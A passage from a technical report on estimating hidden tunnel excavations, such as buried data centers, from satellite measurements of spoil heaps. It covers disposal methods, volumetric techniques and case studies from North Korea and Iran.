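The plan was to send 4.6 million tonnes, but only a little over 3 million arrived. Some clay stuck together on the voyage and blocked the conveyor. Other material was too wet to ship safely, and the barges that could have carried it were not allowed into the North Sea. Trucks and barges took it to other sites instead. Chalk from the Thames tunnel was unsuitable for the new habitat, so it went by road to a landfill. A secret builder could ignore habitat rules but would still have to deal with sticky clay and wet cargo.

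Moving rock by ship takes fewer trips than moving it by truck. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Wallasea Island Wild Coast Project* reports that 1,500 return voyages avoided 150,000 truck journeys in two and a half years. At Wallasea's 2,000 tonnes per voyage, the 150 MW case would need about 790 voyages instead of 58,500 truckloads. The ships would need a berth, and crews would still have to get the rock from the portal to the water.

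### Dumping in lakes and reservoirs

Spoil dumped underwater leaves no visible heap or new land if it stays well below the surface. Barges dropped about 2.5 million tonnes of Gotthard spoil into Lake Uri, an arm of Lake Lucerne, where a century of gravel digging had left channels 50 meters deep. Some of that spoil formed small islands.

Builders of the second Gotthard road tunnel are adding 3.5 million tonnes of rock. Trains bring it to a lakeside port, conveyors carry it to the loading points, and ships take loads of up to 450 tonnes, one load every quarter of an hour, according to Implenia's *Sustainable use of excavated material at the Gotthard*. Moving the rock from the 150 MW case would take about 3,500 trips, or 36 days of continuous sailing at that rate, so loading capacity would not limit a 15-month dig.

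The fine material is harder to control than the stones. In 2026, Snowy Hydro received permission to test dumping tunnel spoil in Talbingo Reservoir, where it wants to build a temporary rock platform. Snowy Hydro's *Talbingo Rock Platform Management Plan* (2026) includes a silt curtain, a barrier that hangs in the water to hold back mud, and buoys to monitor water quality. The company must report on the trial before starting full-scale dumping. A builder who skipped these controls would risk a visible plume of muddy water, but the floating barrier would also be visible.

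An ordinary satellite image cannot show the volume of spoil dumped in a deep lake. To estimate it, an analyst would have to count barges or survey the lake bed with sonar, and a sonar survey usually requires access to the lake. Spoil is therefore a much weaker clue when the portal is beside deep water, as at Lefdal.

### Refilling old pits

Fresh rock stands out less in an old quarry, which already looks disturbed, than on a green hillside. The Gotthard tunnel's largest disposal site was a pit near Biasca, left from building a motorway. The pit was in the next valley, so the builders bored a small tunnel about 3 kilometers long through the hill to carry the rock there by conveyor. Crossrail used an old landfill at Fairlop Quarry and another old landfill that became a golf course.

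Dumping excavated rock in a quarry pit leaves no new heap and may look like environmental repair. An analyst can see the pit getting shallower and rock arriving by conveyor, or by trucks or trains that leave empty. With images or ground heights from before the work, the analyst can also calculate the added volume. If the quarry is still in use, its own digging and waste rock will distort the estimate.

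### Why distance matters

Rock is heavy and cheap, so the cost of moving it soon matters. The Victorian Government's *Transport and Local Infrastructure Planning* notes that quarry materials cost more the farther they travel. Longer trips use more fuel and driver time and require more trucks. The number of trucks needed is the loads per hour multiplied by the round-trip time in hours. The 150 MW case produces 150 loads a day, or 7.5 an hour over a 20-hour day. If the heap is a kilometer away and a round trip takes 20 minutes, the job needs three trucks. If the disposal site is 40 kilometers away and a round trip takes two and a half hours, it needs 19, plus spares.

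This is why the Brenner's disposal sites are all near its access tunnels. But a government that wanted to hide a cluster could afford to haul the rock farther. Even at $20 a tonne, slightly more than the average price of American crushed stone, removing all the rock in the 150 MW case would cost about $32 million, less than 1% of the cost of the cluster. Traffic is probably a greater deterrent, since a truck leaving every eight minutes for more than a year is hard to hide from people along the road.

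### Color, bare ground and mud

Fresh rock often differs in color from the surface around it because it has no soil, lichen or weathered crust. Missing plants are usually a clearer sign. Leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, while bare rock reflects both in more similar amounts. Many satellites record both, so software can compare the two and flag ground that has lost its vegetation. Even the 10 MW heap would cover about 650 pixels at a resolution of 3 meters. The contrast is strongest in forest or farmland and weakest in deserts and high mountains, and snow can hide it for months.

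The bare patch can last for years. Euronews describes the Padaster valley as a stony wasteland about ten years after work began, and the builders expect to need another ten to turn it green. Snowy Hydro's plan allows for quicker temporary cover, with sprayed mulch or fast-growing crops on exposed ground. This could hide the fill's color within a season or so, but an elevation model can still show the ground's new shape.

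Rain also washes rock dust and soil out of a fresh heap. Snowy Hydro's controls for this runoff include sediment basins, fences and traps, with separate channels for clean and dirty water. A heap would therefore have either ponds or a cloudy stream below it, depending on how careful the builder was. Logging, farming and storms also muddy streams, but if the water is clear above one side valley and cloudy below it, an analyst can search that valley for a heap hidden by trees or shadow.

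## Measuring rock piles from above and estimating tunnel length

Analysts can usually trace the outline of a spoil heap easily on a sharp image. Height is harder to measure because a single image from straight overhead doesn't show it directly. Analysts can estimate it by comparing images taken from different angles, assuming that loose rock rests at a known slope, calculating slopes from light and shade, or using radar. Comparing images is the most accurate method and works best for irregular heaps, but it requires specially ordered images and good information about the ground under the heap.

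### Stereo images and elevation models

A satellite can photograph the same heap from two angles during a single pass. The top of the heap shifts between the two images relative to the ground around it, by an amount that depends on the distance between the two camera positions divided by the satellite's altitude. If that ratio is 0.5, the top of a 10-meter heap shifts by 5 meters, or 10 pixels at a resolution of 0.5 meters. Software finds matching patches in the two images and converts each shift into a height. In this example, a matching error of half a pixel causes a height error of half a meter.

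Repeating this across the site produces an elevation model, a grid of ground heights. The analyst subtracts an earlier model from a later one, multiplies each difference by the area of the grid cell, and adds up the results:

V = Σ (new height − old height) × cell area

PhotoSat's *Mining volumetrics by satellite saves time and money*, an advertisement from a Canadian survey company, gives typical height errors of less than 30 centimeters on a 1-meter grid. If two such elevation models have independent errors of 30 centimeters, the difference between them has an error of about 42 centimeters. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of cells, but a shift or tilt in a whole model does not. A 42-centimeter shift would make the measured volume wrong by 4% for a heap 10 meters deep and by 21% for a layer 2 meters deep, like the landscaped chalk at Britain's Chiltern tunnel. The percentage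 error therefore depends more on the depth of the spoil than on its total volume.

Shifts and tilts often arise because a satellite's recorded orientation is slightly wrong. Marí, De Franchis and colleagues addressed this in *Automatic Stockpile Volume Monitoring* (2021), a study of large coal stockpiles at Richards Bay, South Africa. For each date, they adjusted the cameras' calculated orientations until several stereo pairs agreed before building the elevation models. They checked the resulting volumes against accurate measurements of the coal.

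*Accuracy assessment of topographic volume estimation using Kompsat-3 and 3-A stereo data* checks estimates of a quarry's volume from two South Korean satellites against a drone elevation model. Differences in viewing geometry between the paired images made the estimates significantly worse. An analyst who has to combine archive images of a secret site taken on different days and from different angles should therefore expect larger errors than a mining company that orders matched pairs.

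PhotoSat's survey of the Peñasquito gold mine in Mexico shows that even a perfect measurement of rock piles can give a poor estimate of the volume excavated. Between January 31 and February 27, 2010, the pit lost 5.54 million m³ of solid rock, while the waste dumps, ore stockpiles and leach pad (a pile of ore from which chemicals extract the gold) gained 6.09 million m³. The swell factor was therefore only 1.10. At the 1.25 that PhotoSat used for blasted rock, the piles would have gained 6.93 million m³. PhotoSat notes that some of the material was overburden, which swells less. Some ore may also have gone to the mill, and trucks would have compacted the dumps. An analyst who could see only the piles and divided their volume by the working value of 1.5 would have estimated 4.06 million m³ for the pit, which is 27% too low.

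### The ground under the heap

Subtracting elevation models works only if there is a model from before the dumping began. Without one, the analyst has to guess the shape of the ground under the pile. A guide from the mapping software company Hexagon US Federal (2014) describes the usual method, which is to draw a polygon around the pile, fit a smooth surface to the ground along its edge, and use that surface as the base.

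This works well on a flat yard. If the real ground is on average 1 meter lower than the fitted surface, a heap covering one hectare contains 10,000 m³ more than the estimate. The method can fail in a filled valley, because a flat surface drawn from one side of the new valley floor to the other would lie almost on top of the spoil, and the calculated volume would be close to zero. Old topographic maps or the Space Shuttle's radar survey from 2000 can help, but their errors of several meters are too large for shallow fills.

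Trees cause a different error, because stereo images record the treetops. If a builder clears a forest 15 meters high and puts 10 meters of rock in its place, the elevation models show the surface dropping by 5 meters. Snow adds false height and gives the software few details to match. A meter of snow on the 8.8-hectare heap in the 150 MW case would add 88,000 m³ to the measured volume, or 10% of the spoil. Alignment matters more on steep ground, since a sideways error of 1 meter on a 35-degree slope changes the measured height by 0.7 meters.

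### The angle of loose rock

An analyst with only one image can use the angle of repose, the steepest slope at which a loose material will rest. For a cone with radius b and angle of repose θ, the height is b × tan θ and the volume is

V = (π/3) × b³ × tan θ

Ratha, Koirala and Ellingsen (2025), in *Geometric Shape Modelling and Volume Estimation of Dry Bulk Cargo Piles*, extended this to the long ridges and flat-topped blocks that a moving loader leaves at a port. For a pile of length l and width w, with sloping sides that each cover a horizontal distance b, they derive

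V = [w × l − b × (w + l) + (π/3) × b²] × b × tan θ

Ratha and colleagues tested the formula on a satellite image, with a resolution of 50 centimeters, of four piles of silica sand at the port of Albany in Western Australia. The largest pile was 86 meters long and 35 meters wide, so with a slope of 33.8 degrees it would be 11.7 meters high and contain about 14,200 m³. Using a density of 1.6 tonnes per cubic meter, they calculated a total of 42,000 tonnes for the four piles. The operator says the site can store about 40,000 tonnes, and they report 95% accuracy on that basis. But nobody had weighed the sand that day, and comparing the estimate with the capacity of a yard that looked full is a much weaker test than comparing it with a measured weight.

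A follow-up study, *Validation of Dry Bulk Pile Volume Estimation Algorithm* (Koirala, Ellingsen and Woldaregay, 2025), provided better evidence. The researchers built cones and ridges from known amounts of playground sand in a laboratory and photographed them from 8.4 meters above. They later removed sand from the base of some piles to imitate a port loading cargo. Software traced each pile's outline, then estimated the height at every pixel from its distance to the nearest edge and the angle of repose. The researchers also made blurrier copies of the images to imitate satellites with different resolutions.

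The full-resolution estimates were close to the true volumes. Errors stayed below 20% in images equivalent to 3-meter resolution and below 30% in those equivalent to 10-meter resolution. A one-degree error in the angle of repose changed the estimated volume by about 4%, and a 1% error in the outlined area changed it by about 1.6%. These tests used dry sand on white paper, but fresh spoil often lies on ground of the same color, and its blocks and fine material can rest at different angles.

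The team then applied the new software to the same image of Albany, with the same angle and density. It gave 45,500 tonnes, 13.7% above the stated capacity and 8% more than the earlier estimate. The estimates for one small pile differed much more, at 4,200 and 5,700 tonnes. Since both calculations used the same image, the disagreement probably comes mostly from where the edges were drawn.

Koirala and colleagues' software assumes that a pile's sides slope up to a peak, so it cannot handle flat-topped piles. This is a serious limitation for tunnel spoil, which bulldozers often level. A square fill 100 meters wide and 10 meters high, with sides at 34 degrees, contains about 73,000 m³, but software that extended the sides to a peak would estimate 112,000 m³, or 53% too much. Ratha and colleagues' formula can handle the flat top if the analyst can see its edges. The rule also fails for a heap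 on a hillside, because the downhill side runs much farther than the uphill side.

### Light, shade and radar

Shape from shading estimates a pile's height from just one image and the position of the sun. Slopes facing the sun look brighter than slopes facing away, so software can convert the brightness of each pixel into a slope and add up the slopes to get the height. D'Autume and colleagues used the method to track coal stockpiles for several months in images with a resolution of 3 meters. Koirala and colleagues consider it less accurate than a drone survey but useful for tracking changes in a stockpile.

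Small errors in slope accumulate across a pile. On nearly level ground, an error of 3 degrees over 30 meters puts the height off by about 1.6 meters. The method also depends on the surface having a uniform color and texture. Coal is a fairly uniform black, but a spoil heap may contain several kinds of rock, some of it wet from drilling, and a damp patch can look like a slope that faces away from the sun. The software also cannot recover slopes in full shadow or behind another pile.

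Radar satellites send out their own signal, so they work at night and through cloud. Software can calculate ground heights from the differences between echoes received by two antennas in slightly different positions. Elevation models made this way typically have errors of a couple of meters, roughly 20% of the height of a 10-meter heap. The two antennas have to record the site at nearly the same time, because if trucks dump rock between two passes, the echoes no longer match well enough to calculate a height. The mismatch is still a useful sign of activity.

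Steep heaps are hard to measure with radar because the satellite looks at the ground from the side. An echo from the top can arrive before an echo from the base, so the image places the top in front of the base. Researchers have also used shape from shading to estimate the volume of coal piles from single radar images, but Ratha and colleagues report a large bias in the results. Radar is therefore most useful for finding out when a cloudy site is active, and less useful for measuring how much rock it has produced.

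### From a heap to a tunnel

If all the spoil from a single tunnel is in one heap, the length of the tunnel is

L = V ÷ (S × A)

where V is the volume of the heap, S the swell factor and A the tunnel's cross-section. Dividing by S converts broken rock back into solid rock, and dividing by A converts that volume into a length. A heap of 90,000 m³ with a swell factor of 1.5 corresponds to 60,000 m³ in place. With a cross-section of 50 m², about 7 meters wide and 7 meters high, the tunnel is 1,200 meters long.

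Suppose the volume of the heap is uncertain by 10%, the swell factor by 7% and the cross-section by 15%. If these errors are independent, the uncertainty in the tunnel's length is √(10² + 7² + 15²) = 19%, or about 230 meters. The tunnel is probably between 970 and 1,430 meters long.

The in-place volume is more certain than the tunnel length because it doesn't depend on the cross-section. Its error is √(10² + 7²) = 12%, or about 7,300 m³. Analysts can sometimes see the width of a portal, but the tunnel behind it may be wider or narrower. An error of half a meter in both the width and the height of a 7-meter tunnel changes its cross-section by about 15%.

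For a data center, length is often the wrong quantity to calculate. The same 60,000 m³ could come from the 1,200-meter tunnel or from a 500-meter access tunnel with a cross-section of 25 m² and about 240 meters of computer halls, each 20 meters wide. The tunnel would have about 8,400 m² of floor and the halls about 4,900 m². An analyst can't tell from the heap which was dug, and needs other clues to the layout, such as the positions of portals and ventilation shafts or the shape of the mountain. Methods that sense the cavity itself, such as gravity surveys, rarely reach deep enough. *Detecting shallow subsurface anomalies with airborne and spaceborne remote sensing* (Morley, Mather and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies in which the man-made structures were seldom more than 50 meters down.

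Under the working values, 60,000 m³ of excavation is enough for about 15 MW, but the low and high estimates of volume per megawatt give 56 MW and 6 MW, respectively.

### Errors that push one way

Rock missing from the heap always makes the tunnel look shorter than it is. The 19% error does not cover this bias, because it applies only if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. If 22% of the spoil had gone into concrete, as at the Gotthard, a 90,000 m³ heap would mean the tunnel had produced 115,000 m³ of spoil, and its true length would be about 1,540 meters, which is outside the range calculated above. Spoil in a lake, under a road or in a distant quarry has the same effect, and more pictures of the heap would not correct it.

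Compaction also makes the tunnel look shorter. With a swell factor of 1.3 instead of 1.5, the example tunnel would be 1,380 meters long.

Other errors make the tunnel look too long. Cutting 10,000 m³ of solid rock at the portal would add 15,000 m³ to the heap, equivalent to 200 meters of tunnel. The heap may also contain rock from an older project or fill from elsewhere. Images from before the digging help with both problems. If there is no sign of imported material and the portal cut is small, the analyst can treat the result as a minimum length, with no firm upper limit.

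### Punggye-ri

The best-documented use of this method is at Punggye-ri, North Korea's only known nuclear test site, where the country detonated six bombs inside mountain tunnels between 2006 and 2017. Analysts tracked the spoil outside the tunnels for years. When North Korea blew up the entrances in 2018, it showed foreign journalists a map of the tunnels, which gave outsiders a partial check on the earlier estimates.

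Much of the early work concerned whether a nuclear test was coming. *North Korean Nuclear Test Preparations* (2012), from 38 North, a website about North Korea, estimates that crews had excavated about 8,000 m³ of rubble. The rubble covered 4,000 m², so it averaged 2 meters deep. The area had grown by 300 m² since 2011, which the article treats as evidence of more tunneling. But South Korean intelligence reportedly thought that workers had brought in dirt from elsewhere to plug the tunnel before a test. Brannan (2012), in *Satellite Imagery of North Korean Nuclear Test Site Shows Growth in Pile*, could not rule out either explanation.

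Piles can also shrink. Carnegie Endowment (2013) reports that a pile at the site was smaller on January 23, 2013 than at the end of December. North Korea tested a bomb three weeks later. Crews may have been using the rock to seal the tunnel. If so, measuring the pile in January would have underestimated the earlier digging.

After that test, crews started a new tunnel at what analysts then called the West Portal and later renamed the North Portal. 38 North's *New Tunneling Activity at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2013) reports that carts were tipping the spoil onto a steep hillside, and it slid at least 25 meters downhill. The depth of a pile like this is particularly hard to estimate from its outline.

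38 North's *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2013) estimated that the pile contained about 2,000 m³ by December. The analysts assumed a tunnel 2 meters wide and 2 meters high, just large enough to walk through, and divided 2,000 m³ by 4 m² to get a length of 500 meters. They judged from earlier tunnels that this one was about half finished.

They left out the swell factor. Including it shortens the tunnel by a third, and a slightly larger tunnel shortens it much more:

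| Tunnel size | Length without swell | Length with S = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 m | 500 m | 333 m |
| 2.5 × 2.5 m | 320 m | 213 m |
| 3 × 3 m | 222 m | 148 m |

The analysts thought the tunnel could be at most slightly larger than 2 by 2 meters. They also called estimates from satellite images alone "often imprecise". Two months later, 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2014) reported that the area of the pile had doubled and inferred another 500 meters of tunnel, which follows if the pile's average depth stayed the same. If the pile had instead kept its shape, it would have grown to 2.8 times its original volume, implying another 900 meters by the same method.

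By early 2017 the pile at this portal was the largest at the site. *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (Pabian and Coblentz, 38 North, 2017) describes it as a steep-sided teardrop about 100 meters long and 40 meters wide, which would cover roughly 3,000 m². Each meter of error in its average depth would therefore change the estimated volume by 3,000 m³ and the estimated length of a 2-by-2-meter tunnel by 500 meters.

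The two researchers concluded that the tunnels could reach the ground beneath the summit of Mount Mantap, under 800 meters of rock, and contain an explosion of up to 282 kilotons. In September 2017, North Korea tested a bomb of roughly 250 kilotons there. 38 North's *North Korea's Next Nuclear Test* (2022) calls the prediction "quite accurate" and explains that the spoil and the seismic locations of earlier tests gave a rough idea of the tunnels' length and layout. But the test mainly confirmed the estimate of rock depth, which came from the terrain, and provided no measurement of the tunnel to compare with the spoil.

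### What the 2018 map added

The map that journalists saw in May 2018 allowed a more direct comparison because it marked the locations of all six explosions. Outside researchers' estimates differed from these locations by a few tens of meters to about 500 meters, according to 38 North's *The Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destroyed* (2018). The general directions of the tunnels matched earlier guesses well.

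The mapped tunnel lengths did not match the sizes of the spoil heaps. On the map, the tunnel at the newer West Portal was about 2,500 meters long, and the sections behind the North Portal used for tests since 2013 totaled about 2,000 meters. With a cross-section of 2 by 2 meters and a swell factor of 1.5, these would have produced about 15,000 and 12,000 m³ of spoil, respectively, but the North Portal's heap was much larger than the West Portal's. The 2013 and 2014 estimates of tunnel length at the North Portal had also reached 1,000 meters by February 2014, half the length on the map, and the heap kept growing for three more years.

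38 North's *More Potential Questions About the Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destruction* (2018) used journalists' footage to argue that crews had probably dug a second tunnel under Mount Mantap to bypass the original one, which would mean North Korea had dug more tunnel than it admitted. Landslides above the original route suggested unstable ground, and a large new spoil heap had appeared only after the 2013 test.

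A bypass tunnel is plausible, but the heaps can be explained without one. If the North Portal tunnel were 2.5 meters wide and high and the West Portal tunnel only 2, the North Portal's 2,000 meters would produce 18,750 m³ of spoil, 25% more than the longer West Portal tunnel. A bigger gap could be explained by a larger difference in width and height, or by spoil that had slid or washed away at the West Portal. Nobody outside North Korea measured the tunnels, and the journalists saw only the entrances before explosives closed them. The map is therefore North Korea's own account and can't be used to check the spoil estimates.

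The tunnel layout at Punggye-ri remained uncertain even with much more evidence than a rock pile. 38 North's *The Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2018) had proposed zigzag tunnels with hooked ends, based on a North Korean animation, seismic data and foreign test tunnels. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, matched the entrance and explosion locations to an American test tunnel in Nevada. The 2018 map showed no zigzags or hooks, but it wasn't an engineering drawing and may have left them out. Analysts studying a buried data center would not have explosion locations to show where its tunnels end.

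Punggye-ri also provides two clear cases of missing spoil. In July 2013, a flood washed away most of the heap at the South Portal. In May 2022, workers reopening that part of the site spread gray spoil on the access roads, probably to repair them, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022). The analysts expected this to make their estimates of tunnel length less precise. An analyst who measured only the remaining heap after either event would have underestimated how much had been dug.

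The 2,000 m³ heap at Punggye-ri in December 2013 was only about 3% of the spoil from the 10 MW case, so the same depth error in meters would matter much less at most buried data centers. Analysts have since used spoil heaps in a similar way at a much larger tunnel site near Natanz, Iran, according to an Associated Press report carried by UNB.

### The smallest change a satellite can measure

With good stereo images, an elevation change of about 1.3 meters, three times the 42-centimeter error, is unlikely to be a mistake. Over a 10-by-10-meter patch of bare ground, that comes to 130 m³, less than the 750 m³ of spoil from one large round of blasting. Satellites can therefore measure a new heap on the first day of digging in a large hall, if the sky is clear and an earlier elevation model exists.

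The limit is higher for an analyst who has only a single image and relies on the angle of repose. As a rough rule, the pile should be at least ten pixels wide. For cones with sides at 34 degrees, the smallest measurable volumes compare with the reference cases as follows:

| Images | Smallest volume | Share of 10 MW spoil | Share of 150 MW spoil | Share of 1,000 MW spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo, about 0.5 m | 130 m³ | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
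| Single image, 3 m | 2,400 m³ | 4% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| Single image, 10 m | 88,000 m³ | 150% | 10% | 1.5% |

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 meters, so they would show the whole heap from the 10 MW case as a pale patch too small to measure well. Planet's satellites photograph almost all land every day at about 3 meters, so they can show when a heap starts growing. The analyst can then order stereo images from a sharper satellite. In the 150 MW case, the heap would grow by an average of 58,500 m³ a month, far above the limit at a resolution of either 0.5 or 3 meters.

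A builder could stay below the stereo limit only by spreading the rock thinly. At a depth of 1.3 meters, the spoil would cover 4.5 hectares for the 10 MW cluster, 68 hectares for the 150 MW cluster and 450 hectares for the 1,000 MW cluster. Averaging over many grid cells could lower the limit on flat, bare ground, but trees or snow would raise it. An ordinary color image would still show the bare ground.

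## Underground projects that satellite images revealed or missed

Analysts can use the size of a spoil heap only once they have found the site. Six underground projects in North Korea, Iran and China offer some evidence of how analysts find such sites and how long it takes. None is a data center, but all involved large excavations by governments that kept at least part of the work secret. One of them, the excavation at Kumchang-ri, caused a false alarm.

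### Kumchang-ri

On August 17, 1998, the New York Times reported that American spy satellites had photographed thousands of workers tunneling into a mountain at a huge site in North Korea. US intelligence agencies believed that North Korea intended the site to house a nuclear reactor and a plant to extract plutonium for bombs, according to a summary in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998). The story threatened a 1994 agreement in which North Korea had promised to freeze its nuclear program. Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* puts the workforce at 15,000, about five times the highest estimate for the digging in the 150 MW case.

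It is unclear when the digging began. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* dates the first satellite photos of tunnels and pipelines there to 1989, but its source is a South Korean magazine article about a defector's testimony. An unnamed insider quoted in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* said the find had circulated among intelligence agencies for only a couple of weeks before the leak. Both accounts could be right if satellites photographed the early digging and analysts became alarmed much later.

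An image probably first drew attention to the site, although officials also mentioned other intelligence that they would not describe. Several signs pointed to a nuclear facility. According to NTI, the amount of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor, nearby dams and a pipeline could have supplied cooling water, and the military unit that built North Korea's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon was also working there. *Kumchangni*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, adds South Korean reports of a large guard force and a high-voltage fence around an artificial lake.

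American agencies drew different conclusions from the same evidence. CNN (2013) quotes Sandy Berger, then the national security adviser, as saying that the Defense Intelligence Agency was "adamant" that the site was nuclear. Berger recalled its analysts saying that the roads were typical of such a facility and the hole was "perfectly suited for a nuclear reactor". The CIA was more skeptical, and another senior official could think of innocent explanations for nearly everything. Accounts of the Defense Intelligence Agency's position conflict, however. One of Nautilus Institute's sources said that the agency's experts had tentatively concluded the tunnels might have nothing to do with nuclear work. CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War* reports that the State Department's envoy, Charles Kartman, spoke publicly of "compelling evidence".

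North Korea eventually let Americans inspect the site in return for food aid. A team of 14 spent three days there in May 1999, measuring the underground areas and criss-crossing them several times, according to the State Department's account in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found a large complex of tunnels, almost fully excavated but mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had installed equipment. The US government concluded that the layout could not hold a plutonium reactor and was poorly suited to a reprocessing plant, though major changes could have made it usable, FAS reports. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later, according to *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

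The visitors saw dams under construction and an electrical substation, which confirmed much of what analysts had identified in the images. But the analysts had been wrong about what the site was for, and the tunnels' purpose is still unknown. Gary Samore, a White House official who had urged the administration to take the site seriously, later called doing so the biggest mistake of his civil service career, according to CNN.

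Quinones (1998), a former diplomat, warned in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that tunneling alone meant little in North Korea. Quinones describes hearing blasts inside a mountain near Yongbyon in 1995 and 1996 and watching the rock piles grow, and concluded that soldiers were building shelters for anti-aircraft weapons. At a mountain resort, thousands of workers had been tunneling since 1994 and had left huge piles of crushed granite, but they were building an exhibition hall for gifts to Kim Jong Il.

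Quinones also recalled flying close to the suspected nuclear site in 1997 and noticing nothing unusual, but this is not evidence about Kumchang-ri because the flight went to the wrong side of Yongbyon. The New York Times had placed the site northeast of Yongbyon, while FAS's coordinates put it to the northwest.

### Natanz

Natanz is Iran's main site for enriching uranium. Enrichment uses thousands of fast-spinning machines called centrifuges to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Construction began in 2001, and an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site in August 2002, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs. Iran acknowledged the site in February 2003, and inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first visited that month.

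The public learned of the Natanz enrichment plant from an opposition group before it saw satellite images of the site. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, explain that the group gave only a rough location. The two researchers, from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, searched a satellite company's archive around that location and found an image from September 16, 2002. The institute published it that December, four months after the tip.

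The builders had dug a pit and put three concrete structures in it, so the images showed far more than they would have if only a tunnel entrance had been visible. Albright and Hinderstein measured the two main halls at about 190 by 170 meters each. They also noted thick walls, heavy trucks moving earth, active concrete plants and a vehicle entrance shaped to protect the halls from a direct hit. They estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000 centrifuges, assuming one square meter of floor for each.

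*New Activities at the Esfahan and Natanz Nuclear Sites in Iran* (Brannan and Albright, 2006) compares four images that show builders covering the halls. In September 2002, soil already lay on both halls, and trucks and steamrollers were spreading what looked like cement over it. Workers were adding concrete slabs by February 2003 and more earth by June. In January 2006, earth covered everything. An analyst who found the site then would have had no open structure to measure. Even with the earlier images, measurements varied. The 2006 report gives the halls as 160 by 170 meters, 16% less area than the 2003 report.

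The images could not show what Iran would do with the uranium. The plant was a suitable size for making power reactor fuel, but a small fraction of its capacity could have made enough material for three bombs a year, according to Albright and Hinderstein. The images also could not rule out a second, much smaller plant elsewhere.

### Fordow

Iran was building a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed it on September 25, 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant four days earlier, after learning that others had found it, according to Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site*.

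Intelligence agencies had known about the site for about three years. Ghosh's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* reports that the CIA noticed in 2006 that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain. But the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, said it took until 2009, and multiple sources, to conclude with high confidence that this was a secret nuclear plant. Fox News reports that the agencies waited for construction to advance far enough to prove Iran's intentions, and that equipment arriving in 2009 strengthened the case. The first reported sign was therefore the anti-aircraft battery, and the agencies relied on much more than excavation to reach their conclusion.

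After the announcement, outside analysts re-examined old commercial images. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, Brannan found no tunnel entrances in an image from February 2000, but two covered entrances and a spoil pile in one from June 2004. The site looked much the same in March 2005 and January 2006. By June 2007, construction materials lay beside the entrances, and by January 2009 there was far more digging.

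Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, added an image from June 10, 2006, that showed no construction activity, and concluded that work on the Fordow enrichment plant had begun during the following year. On this reading, the earlier tunnels were probably an ordinary military shelter that Iran later converted. Iran's own account was roughly the same but gave a slightly later date. The IAEA's own images showed crews building the first entrances between 2002 and 2004.

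Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018 showed that this reading was wrong. They include a photo, taken in 2004 or earlier, of the site's support buildings. Albright, Pabian and Stricker, in *Summary of Report*, conclude from the documents that construction began as early as 2002 and that Iran designed the plant from the start to make uranium for bombs. Brannan had correctly dated the renewed construction, but the mistake was to treat two quiet years as a break between two unrelated projects. An analyst could make the same mistake with a data center if the builder dug the halls, waited, and installed electrical equipment only later.

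When inspectors first visited the inside of the mountain, in late October 2009, they found work under way that no satellite could have recorded. Iranian workers were stripping the pipes out of one of the two centrifuge halls and cutting away rock to enlarge part of it. Some inspectors suspected that Iran was removing evidence of a design for weapons-grade uranium, according to Albright and colleagues. Iran said it was correcting mistakes.

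### Pickaxe Mountain

In July 2020 an explosion destroyed a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iran blamed sabotage and promised to rebuild it in "the heart of the mountains", according to *Iran Is Moving Key Facility at Nuclear Site Underground, Satellite Images Show*, a New York Times article republished by Deccan Herald. The new tunnels are under Pickaxe Mountain, about 2 kilometers south of the enrichment plant.

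Once analysts had an announcement and an approximate location, they found the work almost immediately. *Satellite Photos Show Construction at Iran Nuclear Site* (Gambrell, 2020) reported in October that images showed a new or regraded road, construction equipment and possible excavation, all since August. Tunnel entrances were visible by December. Janes (2021), a defense publisher, then used frequent images to study the pace of construction from mid-2020 to early 2021.

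Six years of images have produced a detailed history of the outside of the site. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from a Washington research institute, combines radar, medium-resolution color images and sharp images from July and August 2026. It divides the work into three phases:

- From 2020 to April 2024, crews built roads and did most of the heavy construction.
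- From April 2024 to January 2026, the site changed less, apart from some work in late 2025.
- Since January 2026, every road has been busy at once, more so than at any time since the project began.

The radar and color images suggest that little of the work in this last phase is new digging. Concrete, vehicles and compacted roads reflect radar strongly, and these reflections increased while the area of bare soil shrank. High-resolution images show crews paving roads, reinforcing entrances, and flattening and removing spoil. CSIS concludes that the project has probably moved from excavation to building inside the tunnels.

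Experts have disagreed about how to interpret the images. CSIS says that excavation sped up between June and September 2025, after American and Israeli attacks on other Iranian nuclear sites. But Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, found "neither an expansion of the site nor an acceleration of activity" over the same months. They interpreted changes in the spoil pile as a sign that crews were finishing one entrance and covering another with rock. At a buried data center, a changing spoil pile could likewise mean either that crews are digging more halls or that construction is nearly finished.

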